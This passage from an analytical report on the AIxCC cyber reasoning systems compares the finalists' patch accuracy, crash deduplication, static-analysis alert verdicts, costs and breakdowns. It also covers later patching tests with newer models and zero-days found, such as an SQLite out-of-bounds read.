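| RoboDuck | All known | 63 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | Up to 5 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Artiphishell | Up to 20 per vulnerability | 11 | 100% |
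| BugBuster | All known | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 3 | 33.3% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the share of wrong patches from Atlantis and Buttercup (16% to 21%) with the share from two simple agents (38% to 46%). The complete systems look better, but the comparison is uneven. The simple agents had to attempt all 63 vulnerabilities, while the finalists worked mostly on bugs they had found themselves and could hold back doubtful patches, which the accuracy multiplier gave them a reason to do. The finalists could also use newer models.

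Artiphishell's perfect score covers only 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues think it reflects strict filtering and the particular bugs it worked on.

The low figures for RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain mostly reflect the bursts of errors described earlier. Surplus patches counted as errors, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two systems wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

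They also observe that the more accurate systems tested patches against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model reflect on failed attempts. Any of these could help, but the final is weak evidence that they do. RoboDuck also tested its patches against every PoV it had, and more than two thirds of its patches still counted as wrong.

For 16 vulnerabilities, at least one finalist produced a correct patch and neither simple agent did. In several of these, the simple agents had fixed only part of the bug or changed the program's behaviour, and two were the Mongoose bugs with misleading crash reports. These 16 are the best evidence that the larger systems improved on the simple agents at repair. However, the count combines the successes of seven systems, so some of the gain may come from more attempts and newer models.

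The finalists missed nine vulnerabilities that a simple agent could repair. In one Wireshark challenge, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and building the program used most of that time.

Seven of the Java vulnerabilities were not repaired by either group. Four were endless loops, which give the patching agent little information about where to look. Another was a regular expression that takes an extremely long time to process certain inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving agents a specialised tool for analysing such expressions.

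Atlantis's results also show how much test quality matters. Kim, Min and colleagues reviewed 42 of its submitted patches, five more than Zhang and colleagues counted. Of the 28 patches for planted vulnerabilities, 27 were correct, compared with only 4 of the 14 for bugs the organisers had not deliberately planted. The researchers attribute the difference to the organisers having prepared functional tests only for the planted vulnerabilities, which made it easier for bad patches for the other bugs to pass. Ordinary maintainers usually lack such tests too, because people don't write tests for a bug before they know about it.

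### Patching without a PoV

A patch could score without a PoV, so the systems could also try to repair vulnerabilities that are easy to see in the code but hard to reach with an input, such as the two curl bugs behind encryption and other transformations. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse all tried this.

Such a patch can pass the build and the tests even if the suspected bug doesn't exist. The three systems therefore limited the number of these patches and delayed them, in case a PoV turned up. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and also required some success with ordinary patches. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, then had a model review each patch and fuzzed the result for 25 seconds. Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

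Team Atlanta, which had decided against such patches, credits Theori with three correct ones and calls this a remarkable sign of how well models understand code. It also attributes Theori's low accuracy to the use of such patches.

With a 45-minute wait, three correct patches were worth between 9 and 17 points before any bundles. RoboDuck lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier, so submitting patches without a PoV might have gained roughly as many points as it lost, even if it had caused the entire loss. Bursts of repeated patches probably caused some of the loss, but the published figures don't show how many of RoboDuck's 43 wrong patches lacked a PoV.

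The case against patches without a proof of vulnerability (PoV) is stronger for a maintainer than it was in the competition. Someone has to confirm that the bug is real before judging the patch, and a PoV lets them do that by running the program once.

A system can also repair a bug it has never triggered by generalising its patch for a similar one. The five similar overflows in Shadowsocks were all in one large function that reads JSON. Before reading "true", the function checked that enough bytes remained, but the limit was one too low, and it made the same mistake with "false" and "null". Atlantis had triggered only the first bug, but its patch corrected all three limits. Zhang and colleagues found that three systems repaired Shadowsocks bugs for which they had no PoV, although two of them never started a patch without one.

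### Newer models on the same crashes

In February 2026, members of Team Atlanta repeated the patching test on the same 63 crashes. Their *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes the ten configurations they tested, which combined four coding agents with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agents ran with default settings and had three attempts per crash, receiving error messages after each failure. The team reviewed all 630 results by hand.

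The best configurations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63, and about 20% of their passing patches were wrong. The weakest repaired about 36, with about 40% wrong. In the 2025 test, Claude Code repaired 33, with 38% wrong. The real improvement is probably larger than this, because the 2025 figure counts a repair if any of three runs succeeded, and each new configuration ran only once.

The model made more difference than the agent. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 clearly improved results. Switching between a company's own coding agent and GitHub's Copilot usually changed the result by only a few patches, and Copilot often did better.

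Of the 145 semantically incorrect patches, 55 changed the program's normal behaviour, which was the most common problem. Several agents, for instance, added a needed null-pointer check but made the function return early, skipping later work. Another 38 patches treated the symptom rather than the underlying bug, and 28 added a check that was too weak. In a challenge based on the Java logging library Log4j, many agents restricted remote lookups to certain protocols, although the correct repair was to disable the lookups.

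The team then tested whether a model could choose the best of several passing patches. They told the selector, GPT-5.3 Codex, only that every candidate had passed the automatic checks and might still be wrong. Three candidates gave the best results on average, and the selected patches generally matched or beat those of the best single agent. Adding more candidates cost more and didn't reliably help.

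The team's explanation is that comparing patches gives the model useful information. A model that sees patches A and B for `read_name` side by side has good reason to check why one needs a buffer of exactly 200 bytes. But a selector can't help when every candidate is wrong, and agents often make the same mistake. The 145 bad patches were for only 34 vulnerabilities.

### Complex vulnerabilities in 2026

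*cve bench*, a later test outside the AIxCC challenges, gave five models 20 real vulnerabilities, and the best model fixed half of them. Some of the failed patches passed every test that the model could see but left the vulnerability in place. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research that found benchmark scores often don't distinguish such patches from working fixes.

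The most widely discussed test came from the security company 1Password. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*) had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, including ones in the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. They chose only bugs whose official fix involved several files, functions or paths through the code. They varied how far the agents could test their work and sometimes gave them incomplete or wrong information.

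In a 1Password study, AI agents wrote 6,080 patches. Of these, 26.0% fully fixed the vulnerability without harmful side effects, while 53.9% failed to fix it, added a new one, or both (Tarre, 2026, *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*). 1Password rated more than a third of the successful fixes as fragile.

Trail of Bits, the company behind Buttercup, published a critical review of the study in September 2026. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, its main objections were that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test, and that the models ran at their default reasoning setting instead of the highest. The review also found that 86% of the patches it examined (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the vulnerability. Trail of Bits was not neutral, because the study singles out its engineers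 when discussing an OpenAI patching programme, as Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*.

The 86% and 26% figures are less contradictory than they seem because they measure different things. Blocking the supplied exploit is roughly like passing the PoV replay in AIxCC, while 1Password assessed whether the whole repair was correct. MultiRetrieval's results had a similar gap, with 90% of patches passing the automatic checks and 49% correct.

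1Password's grading was also flawed, because language models did most of it. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points to results on Copy Fail, the Linux kernel vulnerability in the study, where the grader's answer key contained a bug. Of 783 patches, 248 introduced the same bug, and the grader caught only 24 of those. The study's misleading prompts probably made the models look worse than they would in normal use, but the faulty answer key made them look better on at least one of the six vulnerabilities.

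## How duplicates, static-analysis alerts and linked reports are handled

Before a system can repair a bug, it has to work out which crashes come from that bug. A fuzzer saves the inputs that crash the program, and a single bug can produce hundreds of them. In `read_name`, any stated length from 17 to 255 overflows the buffer, which gives 239 crashing lengths, and each can be combined with many different names. If two parts of the program call `read_name`, the sanitizer's reports also show two different chains of calls for the same bug. lkmidas recalls that in the first practice round, the part of BugBuster that sorted crashes couldn't keep up with its fuzzers.

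Only duplicate patches lowered a team's accuracy, but duplicate PoVs could also lower its score. Under the scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), only the last PoV for each bug earned points, so one sent just before the deadline replaced one sent in the first minute and earned half as much. Not grouping crashes by bug also wasted money, because a system could start a new patching job for each crash.

### Grouping crashes

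The simplest way to detect duplicates is to compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from each input's bytes, but this recognises only identical files. According to Zhang and colleagues, Lacrosse relied on this method and submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability in a final that an outage cut short.

The other systems compared the sanitizer's reports, mainly by error type and call stack (the chain of function calls leading to the crash). Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster used the method of ClusterFuzz, the Google software behind OSS-Fuzz. Atlantis had its own rules for different types of bug. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain compared the reports first, then asked a language model which of the remaining crashes had the same cause.

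No single way of comparing stacks works for every bug. A system that compares whole stacks counts the bug in `read_name` twice if the function has two callers. Comparing only the function that crashed avoids this but merges separate bugs in the same function. Zhang and colleagues found that systems grouping by function or by general similarity treated the five Shadowsocks overflows as one bug. Including the line number would separate the five but would also split a single bug that crashes the program at different lines.

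BugBuster's developers tried the organisers' stack comparison and an agent that looked for duplicates, but both merged crashes with different causes. The team therefore kept a cautious rule based only on the crash location and the type of error. This suited the scoring rules, because a team that wrongly merged two bugs could lose a PoV, a patch and a bundle, worth up to 12 points. Splitting one bug in two had little effect on the score as long as the system caught the duplicate patches later.

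### Using patches to recognise duplicates

A more direct test is to run the crashing input on the patched program. If the program no longer crashes, the input probably triggered the bug that the patch fixed.

According to Kim, Min and colleagues, Atlantis ran each new crash against its existing patches and dropped the crash if one of them stopped it. After writing a new patch, it tested that patch on the crashes still waiting. If the new patch also stopped every crash assigned to an older one, Atlantis merged the two.

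Atlantis compared stacks before submitting its PoVs, but 99 of the 122 it submitted were for 33 planted vulnerabilities, an average of three each. The patch test identified 65 of the 122 as duplicates. Another 17 came from two vulnerabilities that Atlantis had failed to patch, so there was no patch to test them against.

The test's accuracy depends on the patch. If the patch for `read_name` only enlarges the buffer, a longer record still crashes the program and looks like a new bug. A patch that is too broad makes separate bugs look like one. For example, deleting every call that releases memory would stop every double free, where a program releases the same memory twice, so all of them would look like the same bug. The scoring guide forbids repairing a double free this way.

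BugBuster tested patches in pairs. If each patch stopped the other's crashes, the system treated the two as duplicates and submitted only one. The team wrote this check shortly before the deadline, after the organisers had settled the rules on duplicates, and had little time to test it.

The organisers also had to decide which crashes came from the same bug. They did this by comparing crashes and running tests against their own reference patches, which the teams did not have. Their count of five bugs in Shadowsocks therefore depends partly on how they divided the faults they had planted. Kim, Min and colleagues call such decisions extremely subjective.

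### Choosing which patches to submit

Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster each looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop every known crash. Suppose a system has five PoVs. The last three are records for `read_name` with stated lengths of 100, 200 and 255, and the first two trigger a different bug.

| Patch | PoV 1 | PoV 2 | PoV 3 (length 100) | PoV 4 (length 200) | PoV 5 (length 255) |
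|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: repairs the other bug | Stops | Stops | – | – | – |
| A: enlarges the buffer to 200 bytes | – | – | Stops | Stops | – |
| B: checks the length | – | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |

No single patch stops all five crashes, but X and B together do, so the system can leave out A.

But PoVs arrive over several hours, and until the fifth one arrives, A looks as good as B. A system that submits immediately may send A and later need to send B as well, in which case A counts as an error. A system that waits can send only X and B, but each patch loses value during the wait.

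Atlantis, Buttercup and Artiphishell recalculated the set whenever a new PoV arrived, and BugBuster did so every hour. Artiphishell waited at least an hour before submitting, while the other three submitted straight after the calculation. Atlantis and BugBuster considered only crashes that no earlier patch had stopped. Buttercup and Artiphishell reconsidered all crashes, which can produce a better set but may also replace a patch already submitted.

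The scoring favoured speed. In a six-hour delta scan, delaying a patch by an hour lowered the patch's score by 0.5 points and its bundle's score by another 0.25. On a challenge with one correct PoV, patch and bundle, three wrong patches would lose about as many points, so waiting was worthwhile only if it prevented several bad submissions.

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, which didn't calculate a minimal set, had the three lowest patch accuracies. This is consistent with surplus patches causing many of the errors, but these systems also differed from the others in many other ways.

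The rules also rewarded narrow patches over general ones, though a developer would probably prefer a single general patch. At full value, a system that found all five Shadowsocks overflows could earn 60 points, including bundles, if it patched each separately. It could earn only 20 if it fixed them all with one patch, because each patch scored once and could appear in only one scoring bundle.

### Judging static-analysis alerts

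Each of the 13 SARIF alerts named a place in the code and a type of vulnerability, and an alert counted as true only if both were right. Eight were true. An alert that called the buffer overflow at the `memcpy` line in `read_name` a double free would be false, even though it named the right line.

| System | Basis for its verdict | Correct verdicts (of 13) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugBuster | Model's judgement, then a matching PoV if the model was unsure | 10 | 9.7 |
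| Artiphishell | Model's judgement | 9 | 8.5 |
| FuzzingBrain | Matching PoV, then model's judgement | 7 | 6.2 |
| Atlantis | Matching PoV | 6 | 6.0 |
| RoboDuck | Match in its list of suspected bugs | 5 | 4.9 |
| Buttercup | Matching PoV | 1 | 1.0 |
| Lacrosse | Model's judgement | 0 | 0.0 |

Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain never submitted a verdict of "false", so they couldn't score on the five false alerts. A matching PoV is good evidence that an alert is true, but the lack of one shows only that the system hasn't found a crash. RoboDuck initially rejected any alert that didn't match its list and changed its verdict if new evidence appeared. Each change counted as an error because only the last verdict could score.

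The test was too small and too easy to show much, although the model-based systems have the best results in the table. A system that immediately called every alert true would have been right 8 times and earned about 8 points, more than five of the seven finalists did. BugBuster judged two more alerts correctly than this strategy would have, and Artiphishell judged one more. Real static-analysis tools often produce a much larger share of false alerts, which would make the strategy far less successful and caution more valuable.

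Matching a proof of vulnerability (PoV) to a static-analysis alert takes judgement. Kim and colleagues first measured how many of the lines named in an alert ran during a crash, and how many of them a patch changed. These measurements failed because unrelated crashes often run the same utility code, and a good patch may change only a line or two. They then gave a model the alert, the crash report, any patch and the surrounding code, and asked it whether they described the same bug.

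When given both a crash and a patch, the model identified 53 of 58 true matches and wrongly accepted 4 of 234 false ones on the team's own benchmark. In the final, Atlantis matched PoVs to two of the five false alerts.

Atlantis also used static analysis to check whether any harness could reach the code in an alert. In the team's tests, the check recognised 28 of 31 reachable places in C but only 45 of 57 in Java. It could help the system decide where to search, but rejecting every alert it marked unreachable would have dismissed about a fifth of the real Java bugs in that test.

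### Linking PoVs, patches and alerts

Bundles had a much lower error rate than alert verdicts. Zhang and colleagues counted 99, of which 91 were correct.

| Contents of the bundle | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PoV and patch | 85 | 79 |
| PoV, patch and alert | 10 | 10 |
| Patch and alert | 3 | 1 |
| PoV and alert | 1 | 1 |

Most links required no extra reasoning, because a system that writes a patch for a particular PoV has already linked the two. Teams could also revise their bundles without penalty until the deadline. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), Buttercup discarded crashes whose stacks matched earlier ones, grouped the rest by similar stacks, and then merged groups that the same patch repaired. It kept merging as new PoVs arrived and rebuilt the bundles when necessary.

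Of the eight incorrect bundles, seven failed because the patch was wrong and one because it linked items that didn't belong together. FuzzingBrain submitted five of the eight, and its Java bundles lost more points than they earned.

Atlantis earned 136 of its 393 points from bundles. About 22 of those points came from linking alerts, and the rest were a bonus equal to half the value of PoVs and patches the system had already produced, so bundling was less important as a separate ability than its share of the score suggests.

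Bundles affected second place. After accuracy deductions, RoboDuck was slightly ahead of Buttercup on PoVs, patches and alerts, but Buttercup earned 15.3 more points from bundles and finished 8.7 points ahead. All 19 of Buttercup's bundles were correct. Trail of Bits, which built Buttercup, credited the result to linking bugs accurately with PoVs and correct patches.

### Reports for maintainers

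OpenSSF, which advised on the challenges, writes that the scoring was meant to encourage behaviour useful to developers. The bundle rule largely does this by rewarding systems for sending a patch together with the PoV needed to test it. The seven failed bundles show that someone still has to review the patch.

The rules on duplicates fit a maintainer's needs less well. A team loses almost nothing by submitting extra PoVs, but 1,200 separate reports of one bug could overwhelm a small project. Wrongly merging bugs is also less harmful outside the competition. If a maintainer repairs one of the five Shadowsocks overflows, further fuzzing can still find the other four. A system for everyday use should therefore group crashes more readily than BugBuster did, and attach all the inputs in a group so the maintainer can test a repair against each one.

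Waiting an hour would also make more sense. For a bug that has been in the code for years, the delay usually matters less than the time someone would spend reading three bad patches.

The model-based verdicts on static-analysis alerts are too unreliable to be used to close alerts automatically. BugBuster, the most accurate system, was wrong on 3 of 13 alerts. A real vulnerability that a system dismisses as a false alarm may get no further attention.

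## How the parts are coordinated, what they cost and where they broke

A CRS had to find crashes, write patches and link reports for up to eight challenges at once, and run for almost six days. It needed a way to decide which job to run next, on which machine and with how much money. In the semifinal, the organisers gave every team the same fixed set of machines. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that in the final each team got its own Azure account and could divide its computing budget as it liked, for instance between fuzzing machines and graphics processors for running its own models.

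The budgets allowed about $600 an hour for computing and $350 an hour for language models if spread evenly over the round. Teams earned no points for unspent money, but running out early was worse than having money left over.

### Dividing up the work

BugBuster used a common design. According to lkmidas, a gateway stored each new challenge in a database, and a scheduler split it into jobs and queued them for the fuzzers, seed writers, patching agents and other components. Each component took a new job when it finished the last one. When a queue grew too long, the system could start more copies of the component it served on other 32-core machines.

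The practice rounds exposed several weaknesses in this design. The main fuzzers stopped halfway through the first round because they had collected so many seeds that packing and unpacking them took too long. The team added a component that removed redundant seeds, but it was too slow for the larger second round, so the team wrote its own method. The queue software also crashed under the load. The team considered replacing it but kept it and changed the other components to cope with its failures.

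Buttercup also used queues and a database. Each fuzzing worker picked an active harness, fuzzed it briefly and moved on, while other workers merged the new seeds into a shared corpus. Ordinary code, rather than a model, mostly determined which patching agent ran next. According to Trail of Bits, this gave the developers more control. They let the models determine what to do after an error.

In Lacrosse, every worker ran the same program and could do any job. The workers communicated only with a central node, which set the priorities. lkmidas, who reconstructed this design from an interview with the team, thinks it avoided having to connect many specialised components but made the workers harder to synchronise.

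RoboDuck's coordinator was a single Python process that sent jobs to other machines. Theori explains that the codebases were too large for agents to search in full, so RoboDuck first scanned them with single model calls. Some calls covered one function, and others covered several related files so that the model could spot bugs spanning more than one function. Agents then investigated the suspected bugs.

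FuzzingBrain ran its strategies on separate workers that shared a few services. One service ran the static analysis. According to o2lab's slides on the system, another handled the submission of all PoVs and patches and removed duplicates.

### Many components or several independent systems

Artiphishell's developers built their own platform to start its 53 components on demand and pass results between them. Zhang and colleagues consider the system over-engineered and say it missed vulnerabilities that standard methods could handle.

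Long chains of components are fragile. If a result depends on ten components and each works 98% of the time, all ten work only 82% of the time. By contrast, if three bug finders work separately and each fails on 20% of challenges, all three fail on fewer than 1%, assuming their failures are unrelated.

Team Atlanta designed Atlantis around this second idea. Separate groups of developers built its three bug finders to share as little as possible and take different approaches. The one for C compiled each program with a lot of extra instrumentation, which made its fuzzer more capable but could cause problems on unusual projects. Multilang, another of the three, added no instrumentation of its own at build time.

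The C bug finder allocated its computing resources by time, while Multilang allocated them by space. In general, time-based allocation means jobs take turns on the same processors, and space-based allocation gives each job its own processors.

This kind of redundancy is expensive because several bug finders repeat much of the same work. Atlantis used 87% of its computing budget, the highest share of any finalist.

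### Model gateways and fallbacks

The finalists depended on outside companies for nearly all their model calls. During the practice rounds, Team Atlanta ran into token limits, exhausted daily quotas, and unexplained delays and outages. BugBuster's patching agents and seed writers began to hit rate limits in the second round, so the developers had to restrict how many could run at once.

Five of the seven systems sent their language model requests through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. It accepts them in one standard format and forwards them to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another provider, so developers can change models without rewriting each agent. Buttercup and Lacrosse used other libraries.

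A gateway makes it easier to switch providers, but the system still needs a rule for when to switch. lkmidas writes that Lacrosse and FuzzingBrain switched to another model when one failed or reached its limit. BugBuster's team discussed this but never implemented it.

A fallback model may also behave differently. Team Atlanta ran its own benchmark every day to catch sudden changes in model performance, and says Shellphish built an agent for the same purpose. In Team Atlanta's tests, the small model GPT-4o-mini often outperformed larger models, including ones designed for long reasoning.

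### What the systems cost

The following figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from their spending totals and the final scores.

| System | Computing | Models | Total | Models' share | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 28% | 3.8 |
| Buttercup | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 53% | 5.5 |
| RoboDuck | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 36% | 6.6 |
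| FuzzingBrain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 16% | 2.0 |
| Artiphishell | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 5% | 2.4 |
| BugBuster | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 3% | 2.6 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 8% | 1.2 |

At the award ceremony, Carney put the total at $359,000, of which $82,000 (23%) went on language models. The table adds up to about $355,000. The difference is entirely in model spending, and neither source explains it. By Carney's figures, the teams used 38% of the money available to them (47% of the computing budget and 23% of the model budget). The systems made 1.9 million model queries at an average of about four cents each.

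Carney also gave a cost of about $152 per successful task, counting PoVs, patches, alert verdicts and bundles. At that rate, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes, but only about 430 submissions earned points, or roughly $830 each. The $152 figure probably includes duplicate PoVs, such as Lacrosse's, so it isn't a good guide to the cost of a useful result.

The $830 average covers very different results, from a one-word verdict on an alert to a working repair. RoboDuck spent about $1,600 for each patch that scored, the least of any system, while Buttercup spent about $2,100 and Atlantis about $3,300. These figures divide each system's total spending by its number of scoring patches, so they include the cost of finding the bugs.

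Anthropic received about 70% of the teams' model spending and OpenAI 25%. The three models Atlantis called most often all came from OpenAI, but 68% of its model spending went to Anthropic.

Buttercup's developers avoided expensive reasoning models because they believed a mid-priced model would be good enough if they divided the problem well. The system still had the second-highest model bill and was the only one to spend more on models than on computing. Spending on models was at the low end for Artiphishell, at only $2,900, even though Trail of Bits says Artiphishell's grammar-writing component used a sizable part of its model budget.

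Trail of Bits calls the models "money well-spent" and notes that the top two teams spent the most on them. Ranking the systems by model spending gives the final order, except that RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain are swapped. This doesn't show that more model calls caused the higher scores, because a system that finds more crashes also needs more model calls to repair them. BugBuster spent just $1,100 on models but had the second-most discovery points.

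Points per dollar are also misleading because they depend on how long a system kept running. Buttercup showed no activity after the third of the seven phases, and RoboDuck showed none after the fourth. If the phases cost about the same and spending stopped when activity did, Buttercup spent about $13,200 per active phase, close to Atlantis's $14,800, and RoboDuck spent about $8,000.

Stopping early probably made both systems look more efficient. In Zhang and colleagues' list, 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities belong to challenges from the first three phases. Atlantis ran for four more phases and incurred computing and model costs throughout, but those phases contained only the other nine vulnerabilities. A fairer comparison would run each system for the same time on the same challenges.

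### Where the systems broke down

Every finalist except FuzzingBrain had a serious failure that Zhang and colleagues could identify, though they are much surer of some causes than others.

| System | What happened | Suspected cause | Basis for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttercup | No activity after phase 3 | A Wireshark challenge filled its disks | Timing and the size of the build |
| RoboDuck | No activity after phase 4 | The same challenge | Timing, which fits less well |
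| Lacrosse | Crashed after sending over 1,200 PoVs for one bug | Ran out of memory | The team's own account |
| BugBuster | Had only four patches counted | A bug in its patch submission | The team's own account |
| Artiphishell | Missed vulnerabilities it should have found | A wrong budget setting | The team's own account |
| Atlantis | Did nothing on Apache POI | Unknown | No activity on these challenges |

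The researchers offer the explanation for Buttercup and RoboDuck only as their most likely hypothesis. One build of Wireshark produces 47 harnesses of about 455 MB each, or 21 GB. A CRS may need separate builds for different sanitizers and for measuring coverage, and may copy them to many machines. The researchers estimate that the challenge needed about 1 TB of disk space.

The full scan of Wireshark came in phase 3, immediately before Buttercup became inactive. RoboDuck remained active for another phase, so its disks may have filled more slowly, or something else may have stopped it. The logs are too incomplete to determine which.

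A small fault had already stopped Trail of Bits' entire system, Buttercup, in the second practice round, when an overlong file name crashed its discovery component after three of the 18 challenges. The system succeeded on all 18 when the team later reran the round. In the third practice round, Buttercup found or patched vulnerabilities in 20 of 26 challenges, which suggests that its problem in the final was not a general lack of ability.

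But Buttercup's silence in the last four phases doesn't explain all of Atlantis's lead. Those phases had nine planted vulnerabilities and six static-analysis alerts, and no team found a zero-day in them. A perfect result there, with every submission at full value, would have added about 123 points to Buttercup's score and brought it to 342, still 50 fewer than Atlantis. At least 50 points of the lead must therefore come from the first three phases, although Buttercup may already have been having problems during the third.

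The study's discussion makes the later phases look more important by placing the Shadowsocks and systemd challenges, with nine planted vulnerabilities, in phases 3 to 7. However, the study's lists of alerts and zero-days put both projects in phase 2.

BugBuster failed even though its team had made stability the priority. In the semifinal, build errors had stopped the system on one or two of the five projects. The team then collected about 80 known bugs from 40 projects and tested on them throughout development. However, lkmidas recalls that testers usually restarted the system whenever someone added a feature, so it rarely ran for long. The components that chose and submitted patches were among the last added. Before the results, lkmidas worried that even with the testing, the system might not keep running.

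### Atlantis's failure on POI and its near miss

Atlantis did nothing on any of the challenges based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, although Multilang and the Java bug finder should both have worked on them. The fault was probably in something they shared, such as the step that prepared or distributed the challenges, so having independent bug finders didn't help.

The failure probably lost Atlantis few points compared with its lead. POI's seven planted vulnerabilities were worth at most 14 discovery points. Atlantis might also have earned points for patches, but no other finalist patched any of the seven.

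Team Atlanta nearly had what looked like a much worse failure. Atlantis had a rule against patching harness files, because changing the test code doesn't repair the program. It recognised these files by the letters "fuzz" in their paths, which had worked in every earlier challenge. During a last integration test, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names, such as "r3-ossfuzz-sqlite3". Atlantis would have treated every file in these projects as a harness and would not have repaired anything.

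The team discovered the problem only hours before the deadline, after it had submitted its final version. None of the projects in the final had the prefix, so the old rule would have done no harm.

### Why systems missed bugs that fuzzing can find

A baseline that used only fuzzing found 34 of the planted vulnerabilities, and the finalists together found 32 of those. Buttercup, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell each had 28 scoring PoVs, at least seven of them for vulnerabilities that the baseline missed, so each found at most 21 of the 34, even though all three ran fuzzers.

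Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these misses to practical problems with running the software. Some projects didn't use the standard OSS-Fuzz setup that the systems expected. The image library libavif used a testing framework that starts its own fuzzer. PDFBox downloaded its own copy of Jazzer, so a system that had installed a modified version ran the downloaded copy instead. Other failures came from large builds, such as Wireshark's, which used up the disk space or memory on some machines.

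Other systems found a valid crash and discarded it. One double free in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux machines, appears only when the harness runs the same input a second time. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times by default, but a CRS that checked its crashes with a single run would miss this one and discard the input.

The choice of sanitizer mattered too. A vulnerability in the video decoder dav1d involved a signed integer overflow, where a calculation produces a number too large for its type. AddressSanitizer doesn't report this because the calculation needn't touch any memory outside a buffer. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does report it, because it checks for operations that the C language leaves undefined. Buttercup was the only system to handle this vulnerability successfully.

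A few misses came from crash sorting, as when systems merged the five Shadowsocks overflows.

Most of these faults are easy to fix once someone knows about them. For example, a developer can run each crash 100 times or add a second sanitizer build. But nobody could intervene during the final, so a fault that gave the CRS no error message could go undetected. A person running the same tools would probably have noticed that a harness had found nothing for hours and checked how it was running.

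### Would standard methods have reached the top three?

Zhang and colleagues claim that a system reliably applying standard fuzzing and simple patching agents would have placed in the top three. They don't calculate a score to support this, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

Third place required 210.7 points. If PoVs for the baseline fuzzer's 34 vulnerabilities lost as little value to time decay as Atlantis's did, they would earn about 63 points. Each correct patch, with its bundle, would add about 9.2 points. The system would therefore need 17 correct patches for vulnerabilities its fuzzer had found to reach third place.

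In the laboratory test, Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the 63 vulnerabilities. At the same rate, it would have repaired about 18 of the 34 that the fuzzer found, and the system would have scored about 228 points and placed second. The real number among those 34 could be higher, because some bugs, such as those in Shadowsocks, are easy both to trigger and to repair.

Claude Code also produced 20 incorrect patches that passed the automatic checks. On the same assumption, about 11 of them would be for bugs the fuzzer had found. The failed bundles for those 11 could subtract up to 44 points, enough to drop the system to fourth, before any loss from the accuracy multiplier.

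The laboratory tests were also easier than the final, where a CRS had to find the right harnesses itself and decide which crashes to patch.

Money would not have been the main obstacle. Fuzzing every harness in all 48 scored challenges for six hours on 16 cores would take about 75,000 core-hours, compared with the 18,000 that Atlantis's developers planned for a single full scan. Claude Code's laboratory runs cost $120, so a team could have afforded many more attempts at each repair.

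The claim is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on the word "reliably". Many of the finalists' failures came from builds, disk space, submission code and settings, which a simpler system would also have to get right. The claim also compares a working system with rivals that had broken down, and third place would have required more points if Buttercup and RoboDuck had kept scoring.

BugBuster, which used conventional fuzzing and a single type of patching agent, is the closest real example. About 12 more correct patches with bundles would have moved it from sixth place to third.

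## Previously unknown vulnerabilities found during and after the competition

Besides the planted vulnerabilities, the systems found zero-days that the software's developers had missed. Atlantis found the first, a bug in the database SQLite, in the 2024 semifinal.

### The SQLite bug

SQLite has a text-search module that can split text into overlapping pieces of three characters, so that "fuzz" becomes "fuz" and "uzz". A user can set options for this splitter as pairs of a name and a value, such as `case_sensitive 1`. In simplified form, the code that read the options looked like this:

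```c
for (i = 0; i < count; i += 2) {
    name  = args[i];
    value = args[i + 1];      /* nothing checks that it exists */
    if (strcmp(name, "case_sensitive") == 0)
        fold = (value[0] == '0');
}
```

The loop moves forward two items at a time without checking that a value follows each name. If an SQL statement gives the name `case_sensitive` and nothing else, `count` is 1 and the code reads `args[1]`, one place past the end of the list. SQLite had filled that memory with zeros, so the program gets a null pointer rather than unrelated data and crashes when it tries to read the first character.

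Kim and colleagues report that Atlantis repaired the bug in about 15 minutes, including the builds and tests. Its patch checks whether a value exists and returns an error if it doesn't. No other team found the bug, and Team Atlanta hadn't known that SQLite would be among the targets. The crashing input is an ordinary SQL statement with one value left out, which a fuzzer or a language model could plausibly produce. In its account of the bug, the team doesn't say which component produced the input, so the find isn't evidence for either method.

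The team reported the bug through SQLite's usual process. According to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2024), the developers fixed it in their main line of code. The bug earned the team no extra points, according to Georgia Tech. Google's security research team Project Zero later said the find had inspired its work.

### Three counts for the final

In August 2025, DARPA announced that systems in the final had found 18 real vulnerabilities, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and produced 11 patches. AIxCC's award ceremony slides show that all 11 patches were for Java and that the systems wrote three of them without a PoV. Maintainers had found and fixed one of the six C bugs in parallel. This is probably the systemd bug that the slides label a "replay".

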